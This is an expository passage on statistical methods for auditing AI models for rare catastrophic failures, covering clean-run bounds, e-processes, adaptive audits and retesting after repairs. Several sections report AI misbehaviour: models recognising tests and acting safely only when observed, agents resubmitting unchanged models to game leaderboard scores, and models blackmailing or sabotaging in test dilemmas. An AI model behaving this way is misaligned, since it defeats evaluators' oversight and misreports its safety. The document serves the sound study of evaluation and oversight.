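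A harmless-looking paraphrase of one request also raised the estimated failure probability of another model, Phi-4, from about 1 in a million to 19%. Finding no failures with one wording may therefore be weak evidence about how a model handles another.

The method needs a reliable judge of which answers are harmful, an unsafe version of the model that fails in the same ways as the original, and the model's weights, which an outside tester may not have. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query, which is too few to confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000.

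Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training the model to make a failure more likely, while limiting how far the new model departs from the original. They tested this on more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included in the comparison.

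The models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were artificial, chosen because their probabilities could be verified. The larger worry is that the altered model may never produce some failures. If a model can delete a database in two ways and training makes only one common, the estimate will usually omit the other. Estimates from repeated samples may agree closely and still be far too low.

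Other methods avoid building an unsafe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and put more effort into partial answers whose internal signals suggest that a failure is near. Their method assumes that these signals predict failures well.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a related technique, multilevel splitting, which treats a rare event as a series of more common steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps that each happen one time in ten. This method wrongly estimates a probability of zero less often than direct sampling does. The paper also proposes scoring estimates with a rule that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates, which suits an evaluator for whom a false acceptance would be catastrophic.

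### Tasks with several steps

Splitting a task into steps can greatly reduce the testing needed for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with k milestones that an agent must reach in order. The evaluator starts the agent just before each milestone and checks whether it gets past it. If the chance of success is a small number p at every milestone, the chance that the agent completes the task within B attempts, each at a single milestone, is about

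- B × p^k if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and
- (B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps its progress.

They apply this to a published evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tests at each of four milestones. From these 40 failures, the product of the four success rates is at most about 1 in 16,600, with 97.5% confidence. An evaluator who tested only complete runs would need about 61,000 failures in a row to establish the same limit.

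If the chance of completing the task must stay below 1%, the clean record covers between 169 and 185 attempts when every failure resets the agent's progress, but only 10 when the agent keeps its progress. The 169 comes from a formula and the 185 from a computer-assisted proof. An evaluator who assumed resets for an agent that keeps its progress would badly underestimate the danger.

The calculation assumes that the success rates measured in the tests remain upper limits in real use, whatever the agent has done before, and that no other route leads to the goal. The tests check neither assumption. If an agent learns from its failed attempts, or if one hidden piece of knowledge lets it pass all four milestones together, multiplying the success rates gives far too low a number. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents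 complete the whole task.

### Asserting as little as possible

Even with good tests, the evaluator needs a prior to turn a clean run into a probability. Conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability engineers developed for safety-critical software such as reactor protection systems, requires only a partial prior. The evaluator states the few beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. This resembles the minimax rule restricted to a range of priors, except that the evaluator chooses the prior that gives the worst conclusion after seeing the results.

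Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the basic version. The evaluator is willing to say only that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ, and wants to know how confident they can be that it is at most some larger limit b. After n clean tests, the least favourable prior places the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. The good models are then as bad as the evaluator's statement allows, and the bad ones are as hard as possible to detect. The resulting confidence is

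θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a model fails at most once in 10,000 uses and wants to be 99% sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. The evaluator needs 2,663 tests without a failure. An evaluator who starts only 50% sure needs 5,103.

A single failure can permanently reduce this confidence to zero. The evaluator in the example has not specified how the 90% is spread between zero and 1 in 10,000, so the least favourable prior after a failure places all of it at zero. A model with a failure rate of zero cannot fail, so the observed failure rules out that possibility and leaves only the remaining 10%, which lies above 1 in 1,000. Later successes cannot restore a possibility with zero probability.

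Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove a similar result for the probability that software will work correctly the next m times. If the evaluator has divided the possible failure rates into only two ranges, one failure makes the worst-case probability zero, however many successes come before or after it. The least favourable prior puts all of the lower range's probability at a failure rate of zero and all of the upper range's at a rate arbitrarily close to 1. The failure rules out a rate of zero, which leaves only the rate near 1, even though a long series of successes would be almost impossible at that rate.

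Salako and Muhammad defend this result, although it looks absurdly cautious. They argue that it is zero because the evaluator has not asserted enough to support any better conclusion. To do better, the evaluator needs evidence that the software is probably very reliable but not perfect. In the example above, an evaluator who can also rule out failure rates below one in a million can offset a single failure with about 9,300 successes.

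Salako and Muhammad calculate how much testing evaluators with different priors need to be 99% confident that software will handle its next 46 uses correctly. One evaluator considers every failure rate equally likely. Another accepts only the probabilities that prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

| Failures seen | Total tests, complete prior | Total tests, three ranges only |
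|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The two evaluators' beliefs are compatible, but the more cautious one needs five to ten times as many tests. If the upper boundary were above about 1 in 4,600, rather than 1 in 10,000, no number of successes after a failure would be enough.

Salako and Zhao show that if an evaluator doubts that the tests are independent, a growing run of successes can eventually lower their confidence in the model, unless they were confident enough at the start. Suppose that the evaluator gives a 90% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 9% probability to a rate of 1 in 1,000, with independent tests in both cases. The remaining 1% goes to the possibility that the tests all have the same result, with a 99.9% chance that they all succeed and a 0.1% chance that they all fail. The probability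 of the 1 in 10,000 rate rises to 98% after 5,000 tests without a failure but falls to 38% after 50,000. Even a model with that low rate would probably have failed at least once by then, so the unbroken run suggests that the tests are not independent.

### Failures that tests may never show

These calculations assume that a model behaves in the audit as it will in use. One reason it might not is that users ask different questions. A run with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the kind of prompt the evaluator sampled. If all of a model's failures involve requests that never appear in the test set, the model can pass any number of tests and still fail often in use.

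Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another suite with 9,089 real user queries. On a common measure of textual similarity, prompts within the suites scored 0.18 against each other but 0.057 against the real queries, so the suites do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attackers' requests, which matter more for catastrophic misuse, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

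A model may also recognize that it is being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier work found that leading models, when asked, can distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes their behaviour is mixed. In one study, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

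It is also hard to show that a model lacks this ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and finds at least three forms of test recognition that are only weakly related. Of 15 correlations between the measures, only one was statistically significant. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model that does badly on one measure will do badly on the others.

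In the running example, the evidence weakens quickly when a candidate can recognize tests. Suppose a dangerous candidate behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise fails 10% of the time, while sound candidates still produce flags in 1% of tests.

| Share of tests recognized | Flag rate of a dangerous candidate | Clean tests needed to reach break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 83 |
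| 50% | 5% | 190 |
| 80% | 2% | 771 |
| 90% | 1% | no number is enough |

At 90% recognition, the two flag rates are equal, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and testing is useless. Above 90%, a dangerous candidate is slightly more likely than a safe one to produce a clean test, so a longer clean run is stronger evidence of danger. An evaluator who does not know about the recognition will still accept the candidate after 83 clean tests.

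Tests that catch a model known to be dangerous may still miss another dangerous model that is better at recognizing tests. Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem if the evaluator samples answers only to prompts that the model recognizes as tests. The estimate may be accurate for those prompts and still miss what the model does on others.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite audit can distinguish an untouched system from one that an outside adversary leaves alone until the evaluator has approved it. The audit results have exactly the same distribution in both cases, even if the evaluator chooses each test in light of earlier results. The same reasoning applies to a model that, without any outside influence, behaves perfectly until it is approved.

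Stricter standards do not help an evaluator tell compromised systems from sound ones if the two look identical in testing. An evaluator who approves 95% of sound systems will also approve 95% of compromised ones. Approving nothing would prevent the harm, but it would also reject every sound system. Longer testing before approval does not change what happens afterwards if nobody is monitoring the system by then.

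Singh's result no longer applies if the evaluator keeps observing the system and can withdraw approval. In one experiment, continued monitoring reduced security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, though the system also carried out fewer tasks. Such a monitor has to detect some violations before it can react, so it can limit a series of recoverable failures but offers little protection if the first failure after approval is catastrophic.

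## Stopping an adaptive audit at any moment

Auditors of AI models often choose each test based on earlier results, looking harder at whatever seemed suspicious, and stop when the answer seems clear or their access runs out. This is a good way to find faults, but it invalidates an ordinary significance test, which assumes that the auditor fixed the number of tests in advance.

### What peeking does to an error rate

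A significance test produces a p-value, which is the chance of getting results that count against a hypothesis at least as strongly as those observed, if the hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. Suppose the evaluator in the running example tests the hypothesis that a candidate is dangerous, so rejecting it means accepting the candidate. If the evaluator runs 29 tests and checks the results only once, at the end, only a clean run gives a p-value below 5%. A dangerous candidate has a 4.7% chance of producing a clean run.

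Now suppose the evaluator calculates the p-value after every test and accepts the candidate as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. A candidate with one flag in its first 29 tests can still be accepted at the 46th test, and it has more chances after that.

| Flags so far | Test at which the candidate passes | Chance that a dangerous candidate has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 46 | 7.2% |
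| 2 | 61 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 76 | 10.3% |

By the 76th test, the chance of a false acceptance is twice what the evaluator intended, and it keeps growing. Ramdas and Wang (2025) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that, in most ordinary settings, someone who keeps checking the results this way, with no limit on the number of tests, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

Medical statisticians found a partial remedy decades ago. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks at a trial's data can raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. But researchers have to plan the number and timing of the looks, which an auditor following up surprises can't do.

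The expected-value rule doesn't have this problem, because a posterior probability doesn't depend on why testing stopped, but the rule does need a prior. An evaluator who wants to stop at any time and still have a guaranteed error rate without a prior can use an e-process.

### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the measure averages at most 1 when the evaluator stops, under any stopping rule that doesn't depend on future results.

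The usual way to build one is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of wealth and bets against the hypothesis. Before each test, the gambler chooses a multiplier to apply to the wealth for each possible result. These multipliers must average at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. No betting strategy can then make money on average against a true hypothesis, so a large gain in wealth is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

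To test the hypothesis that a candidate is dangerous, the gambler bets on clean tests. In the running example, a fair bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a clean test and by 0.1 after a flag. For a dangerous candidate, which produces a flag 10% of the time, the average is

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

The multipliers are the reciprocals of the likelihood ratios that the SPRT uses, because here the evidence has to favour soundness. Ramdas and Wang prove that no other fair bet makes the wealth grow faster in the long run if the candidate is sound.

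Ville's inequality turns wealth into an error rate. If the hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 1/α, and let r be the chance of reaching it when the hypothesis is true. The average final wealth is at least r/α, because wealth is never negative. It is also at most 1, so r cannot exceed α. This bound covers every moment of the audit, so the auditor can check the results repeatedly without raising the chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis above α.

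With α at 5%, the gambler needs a wealth of 20. If the first ten tests are clean, the wealth rises to 2.59. A flag on the eleventh test then cuts it to 0.26. If the next 46 tests are all clean, the wealth reaches 20.8 and the evaluator accepts the candidate at the 57th test. With α at one in a million, the wealth has to reach a million.

| Flags so far | Test at which the candidate passes, α = 5% | Test at which it passes, α = 0.000001 |
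|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 145 |
| 1 | 57 | 171 |
| 2 | 82 | 196 |
| 3 | 107 | 221 |

An audit that can stop at any time needs only three more tests than the invalid p-value method when a candidate has no flags, but 31 more when a candidate has three. At one in a million, a candidate with no flags needs 145 tests, the same as under the SPRT.

E-processes also let one evaluator continue where another stopped. If a government institute finishes its tests with a wealth of 15, a second tester can start from 15 and continue multiplying. Ramdas and Wang prove that this is valid even if the second tester saw the first results before deciding to take part and designing the new tests. This would suit AI audits, where several organisations often get a few days each with the same model.

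The bets have to be fair for every test the evaluator might choose, and adaptive auditing can break this condition. Suppose a dangerous candidate fails 10% of tests on average but only 2% of coding tests, and the evaluator chooses more and more coding tests. On those tests, the same bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.08 on average, so the wealth grows even though the candidate is dangerous. Ville's inequality no longer applies. An evaluator who chooses tests freely needs a hypothesis that covers all of them.

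### Two hypotheses for one audit

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out which hypotheses an adaptive audit can test. Practitioners often use only 10 to 50 cases and pick them as they go. Because they look for hard cases, they can't use the results to estimate the system's average performance in the usual way.

In this framework, a failure mode is a group of queries that makes up at least a share ε of all use and on which the system's average score is below a target q. The audit tests two hypotheses at the same time. The audit budget m is the number of cases the auditor may use to find a failure mode.

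| | Model's hypothesis | Auditor's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No group with a share of at least ε scores below q | By case m at the latest, the auditor's choices settle on groups that score below q |
| Evidence against it | Wrong answers | Right answers from case m onwards |
| Conclusion if rejected | The system has a failure mode | The system passes this audit |

If V(S_t) is the system's average score on the group that the auditor picks for case t, the auditor's hypothesis is that for some τ ≤ m,

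V(S_t) < q for every t ≥ τ.

At most one of the two hypotheses can be true. Both are false when the system has a failure mode that this particular auditor never finds.

The model's hypothesis is easier to test. It covers every sizeable group, so a bet against it stays fair whichever group the auditor picks. Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets that the true score is 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.40 / 0.15, or 2.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60 / 0.85, or 0.71. Six wrong answers in ten cases would raise the wealth to about 89, well above the 20 needed at α = 5%.

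Zhou and colleagues improve on this bet in two ways. First, the auditor can estimate the failure rate from earlier answers instead of fixing it at the start. The bets remain fair because each one uses only past results. Second, the auditor can divide the starting wealth among many possible starting times, so that a slow learner doesn't lose everything on early bets before finding out where the system is weak.

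### Why a pass has to wait

An auditor can report a failure mode at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully certify a pass before case m. Before then, the chance of correctly declaring a pass is at most α, the permitted chance of declaring one wrongly. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the results and declaring a pass at random with probability α.

The proof compares two auditors. Suppose m is 40 and both auditors choose the same groups for the first 39 cases, so their results up to that point have the same distribution. From the 40th case on, one auditor picks only groups in which the system fails, while the other never settles on a failure mode. A test that can pass the system before case 40 will do so equally often for both auditors, but a pass is an error for the auditor who goes on to find the failures. Since the test must keep the probability of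 that error below α, it can't pass the system before case 40 more often than α for either auditor.

The auditor therefore waits until case m to start betting on right answers. If a deadline ends an outside tester's access after 30 of 40 planned cases, the tester may already have proved that the system has a failure mode, but can't have certified a pass, however good the answers were. A smaller m makes an early pass possible only by making the audit less demanding. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger m where the stakes are high or the failure modes may be rare.

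### A pass is only as good as the auditor

The audit stops when the wealth from either set of bets reaches 1/α. At most one of the hypotheses is true, so the overall chance of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most α, with no correction for running two tests. This guarantee does not protect against a failure mode that the auditor would never have found. If the system has one, the auditor's hypothesis is false, and passing the system is statistically correct even though it is a false acceptance for the evaluator.

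A pass certifies that the system is robust everywhere only if the auditor is strong enough. Zhou and colleagues call a strategy asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle on groups that score below q. With such a strategy, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit. Random sampling combined with a good statistical model of where the system fails can satisfy this condition, and so can some active learning and bandit methods. But the theorem applies only in the limit, so it doesn't show how likely an auditor with a budget of 40 is to miss a failure mode.

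The experiments show how much the auditor matters. The first used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated the answers, giving the system varying degrees of weakness in chemistry, including none. They set q at 85%, ε at 5%, α at 5% and m at 40, and ran each setting 100 times with at most 250 cases per run.

An auditor that already knew the failure mode could prove it existed with 15 to 25 cases. An adaptive auditor needed more because it had to learn from the answers where the system was weak. It did best when it used both improvements to the betting. Auditors that sampled evenly across subjects, or fixed their sampling plan before the audit, missed failure modes much more often and frequently passed the faulty system. When there was no failure mode, the better auditors took longer to pass the system because they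 were better at finding its weakest areas.

In the second experiment, a language model extracted facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from 81 clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 28 categories in each note, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model's output matched the experts' labels 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With q at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned which categories were weak and concentrated on them, and the test with both improvements again found the problem most reliably.

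Neither experiment resembles a search for a rare catastrophe, since chemistry made up 42% of the GPQA questions and 11 of the 28 clinical categories scored below the target. The auditor also needs to know how common a group of queries is. An auditor who writes test cases, as many red teams do, may prove that the system fails on a group smaller than ε, or may pass a system that fails on questions nobody thought to write.

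### From 5% to one in a million

An α of 5% is a convention for research, and it is far too loose for a ruinous error. If each dangerous candidate in the running example had a 5% chance of passing, the expected loss from false acceptances would be

0.2 × 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 units per candidate.

Discarding every candidate untested would lose only 800 units. If α is one in a million, the expected loss from false acceptances falls to 2 units.

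The stricter threshold alone adds a manageable number of cases. Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets that the system's true score is 95%. Each right answer after case m multiplies the wealth by 0.95 / 0.85, so 27 right answers in a row are enough at the 5% threshold and 125 at the one-in-a-million threshold.

The target q is the more serious obstacle. A system that gives dangerous help in 15% of cases would be unacceptable, and an evaluator might want to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 in every group tested. A right answer can then multiply the wealth by at most 1 / 0.9999. Even if every answer is right, the auditor needs 29,956 of them at α = 5%, the same as in the clean-run calculation, and about 138,000 at α = one in a million. A smaller α also doesn't help with failure modes the auditor can't find, so an evaluator with a weak auditor should improve it before tightening α.

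### Why a precise estimate is not enough

Many tools for shortening evaluations serve a different purpose. For example, *optstop*, released by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, stops testing when the 97% interval for a model's score is narrow enough, by default under five percentage points. Pilditch adds a stability rule, which ends testing when further results barely narrow the interval. The tool checks precision both for repeated attempts at one task and for whole groups of tasks. A group that satisfies neither rule runs to its full budget.

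In the nine evaluations, which had about 2,000 planned trials each, the tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. The shortened runs gave scores within 2.2 points of the full ones, and within 0.6 points on average. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests that evaluators first try the tool on a completed evaluation, then use a "shadow mode" that completes every planned trial and reports how many the tool would have saved, and only then let it stop tests live.

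The tool has a safeguard for success rates below 1%: it multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so testing continues longer. None of the nine evaluations triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%.

Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, while with it, the tool stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. However, the safeguard in that experiment applied to any estimate below 10%. Under the default threshold of 1%, an estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it.

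A precise estimate does not limit false acceptances. The width of an interval does not show whether the score inside it is acceptable, so the evaluator still needs a rule for accepting or discarding the model. The interval may also be too wide for the decision. Even with the safeguard, the tool can stop when the interval runs from 0% to just under 1%. If the evaluator can tolerate dangerous help only once in 10,000 requests, that interval includes rates almost a hundred times the limit.

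The interval may also miss the true value. Pilditch describes the width as a precision target rather than an accuracy guarantee, and in one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. That can be good enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but an evaluator who treated the upper end of such an interval as a safe limit could be wrong far more often than intended.

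*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmark tests, likewise distinguishes stopping at a target precision from anytime-valid methods, which allow a check after every result. An evaluator could combine the two, using a precision rule to quickly estimate a model's performance across hundreds of tasks and the slower e-process only for the few failures that would be catastrophic.

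### Changed behaviour and unequal treatment

Sequential betting can also show whether a model has changed since an evaluator approved it. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the same prompts to the approved version and the current one and score both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier scores, places the next bet. If the approved version scores b and the current one b′, the wealth is multiplied by

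(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where ε is now the amount of change that the evaluator is willing to tolerate. If nothing has changed, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the bet can't make money on average. If the average difference is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, and the bet is still fair.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models and saved ten altered versions of each. With at most 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of one model, Llama 3, almost 80% of the time. It raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of comparisons between a model and itself. The test requires only the ability to query both versions, so an outside evaluator such as a regulator could run it on a deployed model.

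However, the test's guarantee covers only false alarms. With any fixed number of prompts, the test may miss a real change, and it only looks for changes in the behaviour that the evaluator scores. An evaluator worried about releasing a dangerous model shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as a new approval.

Fairness audits use similar tests to check whether a system treats two groups of people differently. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), the auditor bets against the hypothesis of equal treatment and rejects it when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the audit has to end earlier, the auditor can draw one random number U between 0 and 1 and reject the hypothesis if the wealth is at least U/α. The chance of wrongly rejecting it is still at most α.

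The size of the difference affects the length of such an audit more than the strictness of α does. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) considers audits that follow several streams of data at once. For a test on one stream, the expected number of observations grows at most in proportion to

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(α × Δ²)),

where Δ is the distance between the true average and the one under the hypothesis. If Δ is 0.1 and α is 5%, halving Δ makes this expression almost five times as large. Tightening α to one in a million only multiplies it by 2.4.

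An audit may also have to test whether a gap between groups exceeds an amount the law permits. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) find that such audits often run out of queries without an answer when the gap is close to that amount. They treat their stopping limits as practical settings and don't claim exact error guarantees, so an evaluator can't simply substitute these limits for the 1/α threshold in an e-process.

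Which error to control matters as much in these audits as in tests for danger. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) offers one procedure for formal findings, which limits false accusations, and another for early warnings, which aims to miss fewer violations. If missing a violation would be ruinous, a test that limits only false accusations controls the wrong error. The evaluator should instead start from the hypothesis that the system is in violation, require strong evidence to reject it, and withhold approval if the queries run out first.

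## Retesting a candidate that failed and was repaired

When a candidate fails an audit, the developer can often repair it and submit it again, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The evaluator then has to decide how much weight to give a pass on the second attempt. Engineers faced the same question in the 1990s with software for shutting down a nuclear reactor.

### The reactor test

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely whenever sensor readings required it. The power company offered to show the regulator, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such occasions. This was a modest target for a reactor, because there was also a simpler backup system that used no software. Littlewood and Wright don't name the reactor,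 but it was probably Sizewell B in England, which, according to Hansard (1989), was to have a computerised primary protection system and a non-computerised secondary one.

A simulator generated realistic emergencies, each of which counted as one test. The plan was to run 5,000 tests without a failure, although the usual clean-run calculation requires only 4,603. If the software failed, the engineers would have to find and remove the fault, since the regulator would not accept a known fault in a safety system regardless of the statistics. The parties then had to agree on the length of the next series of tests.

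One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and give it the same test again. This ignores the failure as well as the successes before it, so it is less cautious than it sounds. Suppose the software has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and the repairs achieve nothing. It has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, so its chance of having passed is about 10% after ten attempts and 50% after 69, and it will eventually pass if the engineers keep trying.

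AI agents have already tried to exploit retesting. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to repair small language models and caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

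### Limiting the failure rate

Littlewood and Wright's solution is to keep the failure on the record. Let p be the chance that the software fails a test, and suppose that the evaluator starts by considering every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After r failures in n tests, the probability density of p is

p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r) / B(r + 1, n − r + 1),

where B is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Statisticians call this a Beta distribution. The software passes when at least 99% of the probability lies below p = 0.001.

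With no failures, the probability above 0.001 is 0.999^(n + 1), which first falls to 1% or less at n = 4,602. This is one test fewer than in the usual calculation because of the prior. With one failure, the probability above 0.001 is

0.999^(n + 1) + (n + 1) × 0.001 × 0.999^n,

and n has to reach 6,635. The total rises to 8,402 tests with two failures and 10,041 with three.

These totals include the tests before each repair. If the first failure comes at test 1,200, the repaired software needs 5,435 more tests without a failure (6,635 − 1,200). The paper misprints this as 5,335. If the software fails again after another 2,500 tests, it has had 3,700 tests in total and needs 4,702 more.

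The next round of testing is therefore longer than the original if the failure comes before test 2,033, the same length if it comes at test 2,033, and shorter if it comes later. After a failure on the last test, the next round needs only 2,033 tests, because the many successful tests before the failure still count as evidence that the software is reliable.

The power company grouped the emergencies by type, such as pipe breaks, for convenience. The engineers then could not stop at the first failure, because the tests already run would not be a random sample of emergencies. They had to finish the batch and, if it contained one failure, run another 2,033 tests. Evaluators who test AI models topic by topic need to finish the batch for the same reason.

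### Predicting future use

Littlewood and Wright prefer a different rule, which requires a high enough chance that the software will get through a given number of future uses without failing. After r failures in n tests, the chance of no failure in the next m uses is approximately

(n / (n + m))^(r + 1).

A candidate that passes 4,602 tests with no failures has a 99% chance of completing its next 46 uses without failing. One failure raises the exponent from 1 to 2, so the number of tests, n, has to roughly double to keep the chance at 99%. The table compares the two rules, with the second rule's target set at 46 uses.

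| Failures so far | Total tests to limit the failure rate | Total tests to predict future use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

This is the least strict of three versions. Of the other two, one requires about a 90% chance of completing 500 uses without a failure, and the other requires an 82% chance of completing 1,000. Both also require 4,602 tests if there are no failures, but one failure raises the total to 9,450 for the 500-use version and 9,681 for the 1,000-use version.

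Under this rule, every failure makes the next clean run longer. Even if the first failure comes on the last of the 4,602 tests, the repaired software needs another 4,627 clean tests. If it comes at test 1,200, the software needs 8,029, compared with 5,435 under the limit on the failure rate. Littlewood and Wright consider the longer run an important advantage, since a failed test is bad news whenever it happens.

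Their other reason is that the operator needs to know whether the system will work when needed, and a limit on the failure rate doesn't establish that. Being 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, by any amount up to failure on every use. Software that meets this limit by passing 4,602 tests without a failure has a 1.0% chance of failing at least once in its next 46 uses. If it meets the limit after one failure and 6,635 tests, the chance is 1.4%, and after nine failures and 18,778 tests it is 2.4%. A regulator who uses the limit therefore accepts a higher chance of failure from software that has needed many repairs.

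The preferred rule still requires far too much testing for a widely used AI model if any failure would be catastrophic. It requires about 99 million clean tests for a 99% chance of no failure in a million uses, and about twice as many after one failure. Salako and Muhammad found that an evaluator who can justify only part of the prior needs even longer runs of clean tests.

### Repairs that make things worse

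Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright defend this assumption on the grounds that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to that rate. Individual software faults' contributions vary by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. But Littlewood and Wright admit that the rules are not cautious enough about bad repairs, which could introduce a new fault of any size.

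This gap is more serious for AI models. A programmer can often repair software by changing a few lines, whereas retraining may adjust the whole model, so tests of the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. A simple precaution is to count the failure but none of the successes before it, as if the model had failed its first test. In the reactor example, this would require 9,228 failure-free tests after the repair.

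Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine what an evaluator can conclude when a new version is probably, but not certainly, at least as reliable as the old one. In one example, the old version's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the evaluator is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, the most cautious estimate of its failure rate stays at or above about 1 in 9,500, however many tests it passes. With 99% confidence, the limit is about 1 in 100,000. The limit exists because the remaining doubt might apply to the cases where the old version was excellent, so the evaluator cannot rule out that the change made an excellent system worse.

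Even an evaluator who is certain that the repaired version is no worse than the old one can be too optimistic if they start with the old version's range of likely failure rates and update it on the new tests. The repair may have turned a frequent failure, which tests would soon reveal, into a rarer one that they usually miss. In one example, after 100,000 clean tests, this method gives a failure rate of 1 in 112,000, while the cautious estimate is 1 in 38,000.

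### Do repairs to trained behaviour generalise?

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful or malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They then tried to repair it by training it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired model gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions. When it was told to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure-code data, it gave bad answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that instruction. The original GPT-4o gave none.

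An evaluator who knew about this cue would need about 730 clean tests to rule out a rate of 0.41% with 95% confidence. Without the cue, ruling out the lower rate would take about ten times as many. Filtering the training data may not solve the problem either if some bad data remains, because models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when the cue was present.

Training a model on cases like those in the test can also hide a failure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional dilemmas. In one experiment, training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced a model's rate of misbehaviour in these tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning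 reduced the rate to about 3%. But training directly on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

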